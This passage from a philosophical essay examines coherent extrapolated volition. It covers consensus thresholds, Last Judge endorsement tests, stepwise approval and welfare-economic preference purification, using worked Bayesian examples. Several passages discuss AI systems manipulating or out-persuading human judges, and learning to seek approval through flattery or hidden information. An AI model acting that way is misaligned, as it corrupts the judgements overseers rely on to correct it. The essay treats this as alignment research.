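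Jonas's colleagues also share their sources, so their number should not worry him much. His own persistence is equally weak evidence, since he might persist even if he were wrong. He needs the death rates on the wards, which do not depend on what anyone was taught.

The reader's worry that the best vision might belong to a rare few applies to people like Jonas. Wiser people could be given more weight, but Yudkowsky strongly dislikes this solution and says that programmers who defined wisdom themselves would be taking over the world by proxy. In the 1840s, the extra weight would probably have gone to the professors rather than to Jonas. Yudkowsky would rather extrapolate everyone further, so Jonas has to hope that his colleagues' extrapolated selves come to agree with him. They probably will if the extrapolation includes the truth about infection, but not if it includes only the accepted science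 of their day.

A similar problem arises within one person's mind. In 2010 the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath objected that a person who starts with unreasonable judgements could follow the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly and still end up with unreasonable views. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Rawls wanted people to begin with judgements made in circumstances suited to moral thought, but Mara may be calm and sincere when she judges that she should obey.

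Baumberger and Brun accept that coherence is not enough, and require some of a person's resulting commitments to have credibility independent of their fit with the others. *In defense of reflective equilibrium* (2013) argues that critics have misunderstood the method and that it does not have the usual faults of inward-looking coherence theories. If credibility can come from outside, the method is less vulnerable to Mara's error about the founder, because his record of predictions can count against him. Her love of obedience is harder to test this way. According to idealizing subjectivism, nothing outside her own attitudes makes obedience good or bad for her, so it isn't clear where independent credibility for that value could come from.

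### Coherent fanaticism

Strong emotions and a settled philosophy make a person's values more coherent, and fanatics have both. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanatics partly by their absolute certainty, and reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries. The researchers asked, among other things, whether people agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. They analyzed the answers of the 1,084 people who met their criteria, which included passing attention checks.

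The main figures include only people who agreed with this, separately chose "forever" as the right length of unbearable pain for the most evil people, and said at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. These people made up 11 to 14 per cent of participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

The essay cautions that the samples came from online panels and do not represent whole countries, and that some participants may have read the question as asking whether they disapproved of evil people. In Pakistan, 51 per cent agreed with the statement about hell, but only 25 per cent also chose "forever", and about 10.5 per cent met all three conditions. The researchers excluded 87 per cent of the Pakistani sample, which they call their least reliable.

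Some of these inconsistent answers may be careless, but others look like muddle in Yudkowsky's sense. Discounting for muddle would then remove much of the apparent support for a hell, which counts in favor of his rules. But it would not affect people who consistently want a hell.

The survey records what people want now, and extrapolation might change what they want. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* doubts that it would change fanatics, because many of them do not accept that knowing more should alter their beliefs, and they may wish they were even more devout. A footnote suggests that some might accept a neutral learning process if they saw it as a chance to prove themselves right. Mara might accept it for that reason, but she would still explain away what she learned.

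Online commenters on CEV have disagreed over how much this matters. One pointed out that some people explicitly value not updating their beliefs and might not agree with everyone else within the lifetime of the universe. Another was willing to ignore the preferences of anyone whose mind was so incompatible with truth, and suggested keeping such people happy in a simulation. The first replied that nobody had shown such people to be a minority, at least with respect to some of their values. The second commenter's proposal would make agreement easier to reach, but somebody would have to decide whose minds were incompatible with truth, and Jonas's professors might well have included him.

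According to the essay, rival fanatical movements usually see each other as mortal enemies, so many of their wishes should cancel out. They might still agree on something vague. For example, two fanatics from different religions could both want a hell for "all evil people", each expecting the other to be in it. A designer can expose the disagreement by requiring agreement on a detailed outcome instead of a phrase. The intended victims would also object strongly and without muddle, and the rules make it easier to block a plan than to approve one. Together, these protections would probably stop a minority from creating a hell.

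A minority's power to block outcomes may be the greater danger. The essay warns that requiring large majorities could let minorities veto outcomes that would be very good by most other people's values. Suppose 15 per cent of humanity still want a hell after extrapolation and the rest want to prohibit it. The minority can block the prohibition if the system treats it as a positive law that needs 90 per cent support, but not if the system treats it as a warning against one terrible outcome, which needs far less support. Yudkowsky's asymmetry favors the second reading, provided the system classifies the prohibition correctly.

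The essay tentatively proposes a universal law against deliberately inflicting extreme involuntary suffering on any sentient being, rather than leaving this to a vote. Yudkowsky expects extrapolated humanity to adopt some bill of rights, but refuses to write one in advance. He says that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Writing the law now risks making a mistake permanent, but leaving it out risks giving an entrenched majority too much power.

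### Limiting action under disagreement

A defender of thresholds can accept that agreement does not prove anyone right. Yudkowsky says that CEV has no moral authority and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match its result. He guesses that humanity would want only emergency help from it and would decide the rest of its future for itself. A threshold then answers the political question of when a very powerful system may act on people who disagree. Requiring broad agreement stops any one faction from using the system against the others, even if every faction is mistaken about something.

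I find this defense convincing where a mistake affects only the people who share it. If every adult in Mara's sect wants to live by the founder's rules, a system that lets them has at least not imposed anyone else's rules on them. The defense is weaker for their children, who did not choose the sect. In a related case, Yudkowsky worries that giving infants whatever their own extrapolated wishes implied might lead them away from becoming human at all. He suspects most people would want to prevent that, even though the infants could not agree. If the threshold excludes children, Mara's children are left to her, but if it includes them, the system has to extrapolate their wishes under some imagined upbringing.

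Somebody also has to choose the thresholds, including how much agreement is enough and how far to extrapolate before measuring it. In Yudkowsky's story, al-Qaeda programmers advise him to extrapolate to medium distance, even against muddled opposition at short distance, because they think this is far enough for everyone to accept Islam. He is willing to go that far too, although he presumably expects a different result. People with opposite hopes can therefore agree on a threshold, as long as they do so before anyone sees the outcome. Leaving the choice to extrapolated humanity only postpones the problem, because the system needs an initial threshold to count that vote.

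Wherever the threshold is set, failing to reach it usually favors the existing arrangement. That leaves some people badly off, even if, as Yudkowsky says, humanity will be no worse off than before if the programmers call off the project. If Jonas's hospital required broad agreement before changing anything, his colleagues' objections would stop doctors from washing their hands, and women would go on dying of fever. Slaveholders might have blocked abolition under the rule that lets a strong 10 per cent counter a muddled 60 per cent, because they were a minority with a strong interest and often a settled philosophy. Yudkowsky hopes that extrapolation would change such people before the system counts their wishes, since he wants it to reach the point where we look back in horror at practices that now seem normal. But as long as their error survives the extrapolation, the threshold protects the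 practice they defend.

A designer could soften this by letting disagreement lead to a small, reversible trial instead of no action. Jonas's hospital could require handwashing on one ward, leave another as it was, and publish the number of deaths on each. His colleagues could agree to the trial without first accepting his theory. Mara's teachers would find it harder to agree to a trial year at an outside school for her children, because they think even a little doubt can do permanent harm.

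## Endorsement tests run by the original person

Endorsement tests require the original person to examine the result of the extrapolation, whereas thresholds only measure how far people's extrapolated values agree. These tests are attractive because the person whose life will change judges the result, so the designer does not have to. But that person still has whatever mistake the extrapolation was supposed to correct.

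### The Last Judge

The simplest test is a single check at the end. Yudkowsky suggests that before the system does anything irrevocable, the programmers might look at the extrapolated outcome themselves or appoint a tolerant, broad-minded person, the Last Judge, to do it. The judge answers only yes or no.

The judge can only approve or refuse the outcome, so she cannot redesign the future. Yudkowsky allows off switches but no controls that would let someone steer the outcome. He presents the judge's off switch as the most anyone can do to protect a minority without taking over the world. The limit holds only if the judge gets one look, because if the programmers ran a new extrapolation after every refusal, she could keep refusing until she saw one she liked.

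A judge should be good at catching outright failures. Yudkowsky jokingly describes a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes from its waving leaves. He thinks Fred would object. Fred may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he still would not want an AI to fill a solar system with paperclips. Mara could catch such failures as well as anyone.

Yudkowsky does not commit to having a judge. His general rule is to trust no part of a system until he sees that it works better than he does, and he leaves open whether this requires a person to look at the outcome. He also thinks a judge would be hard to set up safely. He would advise his imaginary al-Qaeda programmers to put safeguards around their judge, because they might discover that everyone ends up an atheist and be tempted to meddle. He would rather they kept expecting Islam to triumph. So he would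 prefer that judges with mistaken beliefs not see results those beliefs would lead them to reject.

His Last Judge checks an outcome for all of humanity, so somebody has to decide who counts as broad-minded. Jonas's hospital would probably have appointed a respected professor. The programmers can avoid that choice by letting each original person judge their own extrapolation.

### When the past judges the future

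Yudkowsky's main doubt is whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, while others would be horrified that federal law had overruled the white voters of each state. He thinks even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He expects something about our own future to horrify us in the same way even if things go well, because going well includes moral progress.

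In the example, a visitor from 1800 would find *The Matrix* and MTV bewildering but might get used to them after a few weeks. Time alone might not change the visitor's objection to interracial marriage, which is a sincere moral conviction. The single-bit verdict makes this worse, because an abolitionist who rejected the future over its interracial marriages would also be rejecting the end of slavery.

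Some outcomes may be too strange for a judge to assess. Carlsmith imagines an idealized version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favorite world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines. This later self can explain the appeal only by comparing it to happiness and to abstract jazz, and insists that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can see the appeal of the puppies, but he cannot tell whether the later self has found something precious or gone badly wrong, so he would be guessing whether he endorsed the outcome or rejected it.

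Whether the test can work depends on the result's distance, in Yudkowsky's sense. Mara can easily judge a short-distance result. If she judges a medium-distance result before the long education it requires, she will probably reject it. If she judges it afterwards, she is already close to being her idealized self, so her approval is close to self-ratification, in which the idealized self approves the procedure that produced it.

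The philosopher Connie Rosati proposed a more modest requirement, that an idealized self's advice bears on what is good for a person only if the person could care about it under ordinary good conditions, such as being calm and sober. The person need not agree with the advice straight away. This excludes advisors too alien for the person to care about their recommendations, and the galaxy-sized Carlsmith may well be one.

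The condition is harder to apply to Mara, who is calm and sober most days. If she hears that her advisor has left the sect, she will probably not care what the advisor thinks. But if she is asked beforehand whether she would care what she would want after checking all of the founder's predictions, she might well say yes, because she expects him to have been right. Asking about the procedure before anyone sees the result could avoid some vetoes, although Mara may protest later that she would never have agreed had she known where it led. A designer could instead rule that years of the sect's teaching do not count as good conditions, but that would free Mara only by relying on the designer's verdict about the sect.

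### What an approval is worth

An endorsement test is useful as evidence only if the judge approves good results more often than bad ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 per cent of extrapolations correct Mara's error and the other 30 per cent entrench it. She dislikes most of the corrected results, in which she has left the sect, and approves 30 per cent of them. She approves 80 per cent of the entrenched ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a result she approves is a corrected one is:

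(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.21 / 0.45 ≈ 47%

The original person's approval lowers the designer's confidence that the result is free of entrenched error from 70 to 47 per cent. Approval from a sound judge, who approves 80 per cent of corrected results and 20 per cent of entrenched ones, would have raised it.

| | Confidence that the error is corrected, before the test | After a yes | After a no |
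|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 70% | 47% | 89% |
| A sound judge | 70% | 90% | 37% |

Mara's refusal is therefore fairly good evidence that the extrapolation worked. A designer who knew her approval rates could do the opposite of what she said, but that designer would already have decided that she was deluded and would not need her opinion. Jonas's approval rates might well match the sound judge's. If an extrapolation adopted the bad-air theory, he would probably reject it after noticing that the doctors had stopped washing their hands. The test would work for Jonas but not for Mara, and a designer who did not already know which of them was right could not tell from their answers.

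The test affects Mara's life more than the table suggests, because rejecting a result leaves her where she is. It lowers her chance of a correction from 70 to 21 per cent, but lowers the chance that the system acts on an entrenched result only from 30 to 24 per cent. Letting the programmers run up to three independent extrapolations and stop at the first she accepts helps a little, raising her chance of a correction to 39 per cent. Under the same rule, a sound judge's chance would be 85 per cent.

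The test is weakest when Mara most needs it, because the same mistake affects both the extrapolation and her judgement of it. If her bias were milder, she might approve 60 per cent of corrected results and 50 per cent of entrenched ones. Her approval would then raise confidence in the result only from 70 to 74 per cent, and her extrapolation would probably have turned out well anyway.

She would still be useful for catching disasters. Suppose that 5 per cent of extrapolations end in something like the paperclips, that she rejects 99 per cent of these, and that she approves 45 per cent of everything else, as in the first calculation. The chance of disaster then falls from 5 per cent for all extrapolations to about 0.1 per cent for those she approves. A designer could therefore ask her to look for disasters without treating her approval as evidence about the founder.

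Another reason to ask Mara is that she may have a right to decide her own future, even if she is a poor judge of it. Doctors similarly respect a patient's refusal of helpful treatment because it is the patient's body. On this view, the test protects Mara's right to refuse, and her consent should not count as evidence that the procedure has found what she really values.

### Explaining the result without persuading the judge

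A judge can hardly assess a future from a picture of it. A judge from 1800 shown an interracial couple having breakfast would see what he objected to and nothing that might change his mind. Yudkowsky guesses that a working CEV should not reveal its reasoning, because people should invent their own philosophies. But he seems to expect a Last Judge to read arguments. If extrapolation led infants away from becoming human, as he feared it might, the judge would see the parents weeping, read the moral philosophy that justified what happened, and have to decide whether to shut the system down.

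When a judge reads a system's arguments, the verdict depends partly on how well the system argues. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose their own topics and were paid to prepare. The AI systems moved people's views 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

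The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the debaters eight hours of practice with a coaching tool and made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, the AI's advantage disappeared. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. These are correlations between group averages, so they do not prove that false claims persuade. But listeners were poor at spotting false claims, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt their partner had lied.

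So a judge who finds an explanation informative and honest may be wrong about both. These were fairly short conversations between strangers about policy, and Mara would hold her faith more tightly than most people hold a policy view. But a system that had extrapolated her would know far more about her than these chatbots knew about anyone.

The system might also learn to seek her approval for its own sake. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe this danger for language models in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. These models are commonly trained on people's comparisons of finished answers, and a model can learn to win the comparisons by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information. An extrapolation system trained on how often judges said yes would have the same incentive.

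A designer could limit the explanation to human length and speed without deciding who is right. But the slowed AI was still about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and Mara would face it alone. Allowing only true statements would also help, since Costello and colleagues found that this rule made language models much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Her teachers and their critics could each still write a true but one-sided account, though.

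A designer could also count Mara's approval only if she still gave it a year later. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. The delay would remove most of the effect of a clever presentation, but perhaps also most of the effect of a good one, especially if she spent the year with her teachers. Facts that answer her own reasons might have a more lasting effect, as the dialogues about conspiracy theories suggest, though nobody has compared the two kinds of persuasion over the same period.

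Carlsmith's rule against persuasion that would have worked whatever the message also suggests a way to test how a system presents results. He credits the rule to a discussion with Carl Shulman. Before showing Mara any real outcome, the system would present an absurd one with equal skill, such as a world in which everyone spends their life sorting a stranger's stamps. If she approved of that world, the presentation would have persuaded her, and her approval of anything else would mean little. Her teachers and their critics could agree on the decoy in advance. Like the rule, the test would miss the egoist novel.

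Even a very successful explanation may not make Mara's approval informative. Suppose it raised her approval of corrected results from 30 to 80 per cent. She already approves 80 per cent of entrenched ones, so a yes would leave the designer's confidence at 70 per cent. She would also need to hear what is wrong with the results she likes. If criticism cut her approval of entrenched results to 40 per cent, a yes would raise confidence to 82 per cent. Every result would need both an advocate and a critic, and the critic would have to be just as thorough with results the designer hoped she would accept.

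### Approving one small step at a time

The other form of the test requires approval much more often. In an online discussion of idealized values, one commenter proposes "little baby steps", with people at each step ratifying the next. The first few might only give people more safety and time to think. The commenter says this works for the most obvious and urgent problems, but that the hard questions about which idealization is best then return. The commenter adds that even simple-looking steps involve value judgements.

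Paul Christiano had developed a related idea in 2012 in a formalization of indirect normativity, which means specifying how to find the aim instead of specifying the aim itself. It defines a goal as whatever a simulated person would settle on after a great deal of time with very powerful computers. The person decides how to extend their own thinking, so the designer does not need a complete theory of good reflection. But the process inherits that person's habits. If it started with Mara, she might begin by simulating her teachers and asking them what to do next.

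Small steps suit Mara in some ways. She would refuse a future in which she has left the sect, but she might agree to check how reliable the founder's critics are on other subjects, and later to read about an unnamed group that does not let its members speak to anyone who has left. Each request is easy to explain, so the system has less reason to argue and fewer chances to manipulate her. But her teachers may have taught her that losing one's faith begins with a harmless question, in which case she will refuse the first step.

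It also matters which Mara gives approval. If the original Mara has to approve every step, the procedure can never go beyond what she understands and accepts, but she can stop it at step 40 instead of rejecting the resulting future at the end. If each new Mara approves the next, the procedure can go much further because the Mara at step 40 has learned from all the earlier steps, but the original Mara has approved only the first step.

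One proposal in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) for representing what people care about is to require that a new value be a stepwise, demonstrable improvement on an old one, from the point of view of the person who holds it. The new value might correct an error or omission in the old one, or it might be a third value that explains when each of two conflicting values should take priority. In the paper's example, someone torn between honesty and tact comes to value respect for the person they are talking to. This test is better than asking for approval alone because each step comes with a reason that other people can examine.

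An existing method, which Klingefjord and colleagues call moral graph elicitation, works partly in this way. A language model interviews people about a difficult choice, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asks what they would attend to in making it. Participants then judge whether someone becomes wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation. Some who first said that the Bible forbids abortion later attended to other things, such as whether the girl could consult trusted mentors with more life experience. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win.

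That is encouraging for people with ordinary disagreements. But Mara's trusted mentors with more life experience are her teachers, so a value that sounds moderate would send her back to them. The test of improvement has a similar weakness. Mara believes doubt is a flaw, so to her, obedience without doubt corrects an omission in plain obedience. Her teachers could lead her through a series of such improvements and give a reason for each.

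Edelman and colleagues list as an open question how to tell whether an AI system is giving genuine moral help or subtly manipulating someone. They also point out that after a long conversation it is hard to separate what people would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. A stepwise procedure is a very long conversation, so it has the same problem. It could record who first proposed each change, which would at least show how many of Mara's new values began as the system's ideas.

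### How small steps add up

A small risk of error at each step can become a large risk over many steps. If each of 100 independent steps has a 99 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, each step would need about a 99.95 per cent chance of being sound. With 1,000 steps at 99 per cent, the chance that all are sound is about 1 in 23,000.

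This treats every error as permanent, which is too pessimistic for most mistakes, because a later self often notices what an earlier one got wrong. Suppose each step still has a 1 per cent chance of taking a sound Mara off course, but once she is off course, every later step gives her some chance of recovering:

| Chance that a step corrects an earlier error | Chance of being on course after 100 steps |
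|---|---|
| 0% | 37% |
| 1% | 57% |
| 10% | 91% |

Even a modest ability to recover from mistakes makes a long series of steps much safer, and entrenchment removes that ability. For example, a person can usually recover from reading a misleading book, but may not recover from agreeing never to read another one. A designer who wants to use small steps should therefore worry less about how often a step goes wrong than about whether it makes later mistakes harder to see.

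Mara can also go wrong without taking any single bad step. Suppose she starts out giving evidence against the founder 0.8 of its proper weight, which was enough for her to reach the truth in the log-odds example. At each step she approves a version of herself that trusts outsiders 1 per cent less, a change too small to trouble her. After 19 steps the weight is below the tipping point of two-thirds.

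A designer could guard against this by comparing each new Mara with the original as well as with her immediate predecessor. That would catch the slow loss of trust, but it would also flag a slow increase in her trust of outsiders. If the original Mara had to judge the flagged changes, she would probably block the increase, which is good, and allow the loss, which is bad.

Adding more checkers leads to a different problem, which is that the last check always goes unchecked. Carlsmith considers a process in which ten copies of a person think for a thousand years and take no step that another ten copies would reject after thinking about it for as long. He then asks why not use a hundred copies, or have someone check the second group. In the discussion of his essay, another commenter suggests sending many copies into a locked room to explore a risky line of thought. A supervising copy would read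 their conclusion only if they all passed a lie-detector test in which they said they had met no dangerous idea. The test might catch a copy that hid something, but not one that was sincerely wrong. If Mara were the supervisor, her explorers might honestly report that the arguments of former members were dangerous, and she would then discard the only conclusions that could have helped her.

### Which self decides

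Both forms of the test give authority to some version of the person. Economists who speak of making people better off "as judged by themselves" also have to choose a version. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing a version when an AI system can influence how a person's preferences change. They represent preferences as a reward function that scores each action the system might take and can change over time.

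In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob is at first strongly opposed to seeing them and scores the first exposure at −100. The exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time of each exposure, the later scores outweigh the first by the third step, and the system does best by converting him. If it always uses Bob's original scores, it leaves him alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learned his preferences, a system following the second rule would keep him one, and convert him back if he ever drifted away. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, and it would happen to Mara if her original self made the final decision.

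| Rule | Whose preferences count | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Any manipulation is acceptable if the final self approves |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Lock-in, or a later self who is miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have come to have without the system | The system cannot help the person improve on that course, and may still influence them badly |
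| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often little is allowed except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | A less capable system that may still manipulate, as clickbait does |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody picks out as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often nothing is allowed except doing nothing |

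Carroll and colleagues place CEV under privileged reward because it uses one idealized set of preferences to evaluate everything. A final check by the original person adds a veto similar to the initial reward rule. Stepwise approval is closer to the real-time and myopic rules, since whoever exists at each step judges the next one. Combining these rules may reduce some of their drawbacks, but Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight rules either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful.

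The initial rule can fail even when nobody starts with a false belief. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, although he will hate the life. A system that follows his original wish encourages him to become a poet and to remain one, even though the man he has become rates every day at −10. In an endorsement test, his original self would approve this result, at least if he cared more about poetry than about being happy.

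The natural shifts rule favors the life Mara would lead in the sect anyway, as does weighting reflection paths by their likelihood, so it is less neutral than it sounds. Jonas's colleagues might wear him down with their contempt until he gives up on handwashing, and under the rule this would count as part of his natural development.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that retelling Bob's story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. Suppose the system shows a frightened man evidence that his doctor is trustworthy. He hates the first conversation but is glad of all the later ones. Most people would now want the system to go ahead. The numbers show what each self prefers but not which self is right, so they cannot distinguish rescuing someone from indoctrinating him.

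The paper's own proposal, ParetoUD, is meant to avoid the question. The system may follow a policy only if every set of preferences the person could come to have would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Among those policies, it picks one that no alternative improves on for every set. This allows influence that all the possible selves would welcome. In Bob's case it allows none, because his two selves want opposite things.

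Mara's possible selves disagree about almost everything to do with the sect, but they might agree on something as small as keeping an accurate record of the founder's predictions. The devout Mara would want the record because she expects it to vindicate him, and a Mara who had left would want it because she knows it does not. The record would not free her, but the evidence would still be there if she ever began to weigh it fairly. Under ParetoUD, though, a single possible Mara could block the record if she thought keeping it was itself a form of doubt.

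## How welfare economics corrects mistaken preferences

Economists have worked on a smaller version of this problem for years. People often choose one thing in one setting and something else in another, so an economist who wants to know whether a policy makes them better off has to decide which choice to go by. Welfare economics, which judges policies by their effect on people's well-being, used to avoid this question by assuming that preferences don't depend on the setting. On that assumption, economists could count people as better off if they got more of what they preferred.

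Experiments have made that assumption hard to keep. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes one in which students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students were given the mug first and asked what they would sell it for, and their median was $7.12. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, so the difference looks irrational, but the experiment does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

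### The rational agent inside the shell

Many behavioral economists treat such choices as mistakes. They try to work out what the person would have chosen without the mistake and judge her welfare by that corrected preference. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, borrowing from the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

The way welfare economics corrects mistaken preferences is close to value extrapolation. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. These conditions overlap much of what coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) means by what we would want if we "knew more" and "thought faster".

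Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example is a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever the director displays most prominently. She has to put something at the front, so she can't avoid influencing what they choose. Thaler and Sunstein think she should pick the order that makes her customers best off. Arranging the food this way is a nudge, because it steers people while leaving every option available.

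According to Infante and colleagues, purification treats a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The inner agent reasons perfectly and has consistent preferences, but the shell gives it incomplete information, miscalculates and fails to carry out its decisions. Purifying someone's preferences means working out what the inner agent would have done with a better shell. Economists do not literally believe in this inner agent, but their method works only if people have some hidden capacity to form preferences that do not depend on the setting.

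Psychology offers little reason to believe in that capacity. Suppose a customer called Joe chooses cake when it is at the front of the display. A psychologist can explain this by saying that the display draws his attention to the cake and that he then gives more weight to its taste. Calling some other pattern of attention "correct" adds nothing to the explanation. The popular division of the mind into a fast System 1 and a slow System 2 doesn't help much either, because System 2 may only assist System 1 when System 1 gets into difficulty, and may not have a full set of preferences of its own.

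Infante and colleagues then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. He knows exactly what the cake would do for his pleasure and the fruit for his health. He could work out which was better if those facts and his own values determined it, but they may not. He would still feel Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front, and he would break no rule of reasoning by acting on it. Even with perfect reasoning, his choice might therefore depend on the display as much as Joe's does. If someone insisted that a rational agent must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner could invent a ranking, but the director would learn nothing about Joe from it.

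The statistician Leonard Savage once had to repair his own preferences in this way. He considered four gambles on a draw from 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage at first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, but Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, a combination that violates his own theory of rational choice. When he set the gambles out by lottery ticket, he saw that tickets 12 to 100 make no difference within either pair. Without them, both pairs offer the same choice between a sure $500,000 and a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He found that he preferred the sure sum, switched to Gamble 3 and said he had corrected an error. But to satisfy his theory, he only had to give up one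 of his two preferences. Someone who felt surer about Gamble 4 could have consistently given up Gamble 1 instead. Savage had followed one short reflection path, and another might have led him to a different preference.

### Hausman's reply

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, answered that economists can identify some purified preferences without supposing that anyone has an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, that is evidence that health matters more to him than sweets. Hausman also suggested experiments that present the options without bias.

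Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in a reply also called *'On the Econ within'*, tell Joe's story differently. Their Joe cares about his health and about small pleasures, and he thinks life should have some room for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had reached the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat fruit. Asking Joe which of these reactions represents his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is. Looking for an unbiased experiment may not help either, because people asked to choose between two options sometimes rank them differently from people asked to price each one, and neither method is obviously biased.

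Hausman seems right about people whose regrets are consistent. If Joe regretted cake everywhere, even in the cafeteria, and never regretted fruit, that would be fairly strong evidence that he prefers fruit. Unfortunately, the same kind of evidence would make obedience Mara's purified preference, because she regrets every doubt and never regrets obeying.

Hausman can also appeal to well-being itself, because he does not think it consists of satisfying preferences. He treats preferences as evidence about well-being, and as poor evidence when they rest on false beliefs or on flaws in decision-making such as conformity and overconfidence. An outsider might attribute Mara's devotion to conformity, but Jonas's colleagues would attribute his campaign for handwashing to overconfidence. An idealizing subjectivist can't use an independent fact about well-being to decide which diagnosis is right.

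Defenders of purification could also do without the inner agent by defining a purified preference as what someone would prefer if her attitudes were consistent. This definition requires no claims about hidden psychology, but Savage's gambles show that a person can often become consistent in more than one way.

### Ranking only what choices agree on

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid asking what people truly prefer and work from their choices alone. They describe each choice situation by a set of options, X, and an ancillary condition, d. An ancillary condition is a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but that the planner does not count as part of the options, such as the order of display. G is the set of situations that the planner admits as evidence about welfare, and C(X, d) is whatever the person is willing to choose from X under condition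 d. Option x is strictly better than option y, written x P* y, when:

y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G such that x and y are both in X

This means that the person never chooses y when x is available. In an invented version of the cafeteria example, Joe chooses among cake, fruit and crackers, which the director sets out in one of two orders. On some days one item has run out.

| Items available | What Joe takes when the order is cake, fruit, crackers | What Joe takes when the order is crackers, fruit, cake |
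|---|---|---|
| All three | Cake | Fruit |
| Cake and fruit | Cake | Fruit |
| Cake and crackers | Cake | Cake |
| Fruit and crackers | Fruit | Fruit |

Joe never takes crackers when he could have cake or fruit, so both are better for him than crackers. But when cake and fruit are both available, he sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. The criterion therefore doesn't rank cake against fruit, and the planner has to accept the ambiguity.

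The ranking can't be circular. If cake were better than fruit, fruit better than crackers and crackers better than cake, Joe could never choose any of them when all three were on the counter, because something better would always be available. Bernheim and Rangel rule this out by assuming that a person will choose something from any finite set. They also show that no other criterion can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice the planner has admitted as evidence. If Joe behaves consistently within each order, the criterion requires two Joes, one for each order, to agree, much as ParetoUD requires all of a person's possible selves to agree.

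That restraint leaves the director without advice on whether to put the cake or the fruit nearer the front. She still has to choose one, and Joe will take whichever she puts there.

She can get an answer by deleting situations as "suspect". If she decides that putting cake first misleads Joe and deletes that column, he never takes cake over fruit in the remaining choices, so fruit counts as better. If she deletes the other column, cake counts as better. Both answers follow correctly from the remaining choices, but which one she gets depends on which column she deletes.

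In a 2008 working-paper version of the article, Bernheim and Rangel try to set rules for these deletions. They would delete a situation if the person was wrong about which options were available or what they would lead to. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before crossing the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. The visitors don't want to be run over, so a planner can reasonably set that choice aside as a mistake. Evidence about the person's mind can help too. If someone picks x when the options are described aloud and y when the description is partly written, a planner who learns that he is blind should rely on the choice of x.

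This rule probably deletes nothing from the cafeteria. Joe can see all the food and knows what it is, so neither order deceives him about his options. Bernheim and Rangel discuss several other ways to break such a tie, but none is reliable:

- The planner could ask the person which of his choices should count. But his answer is another choice made in a particular setting, so the planner would need a reason to trust it more than the others, and asking him again only repeats the problem.
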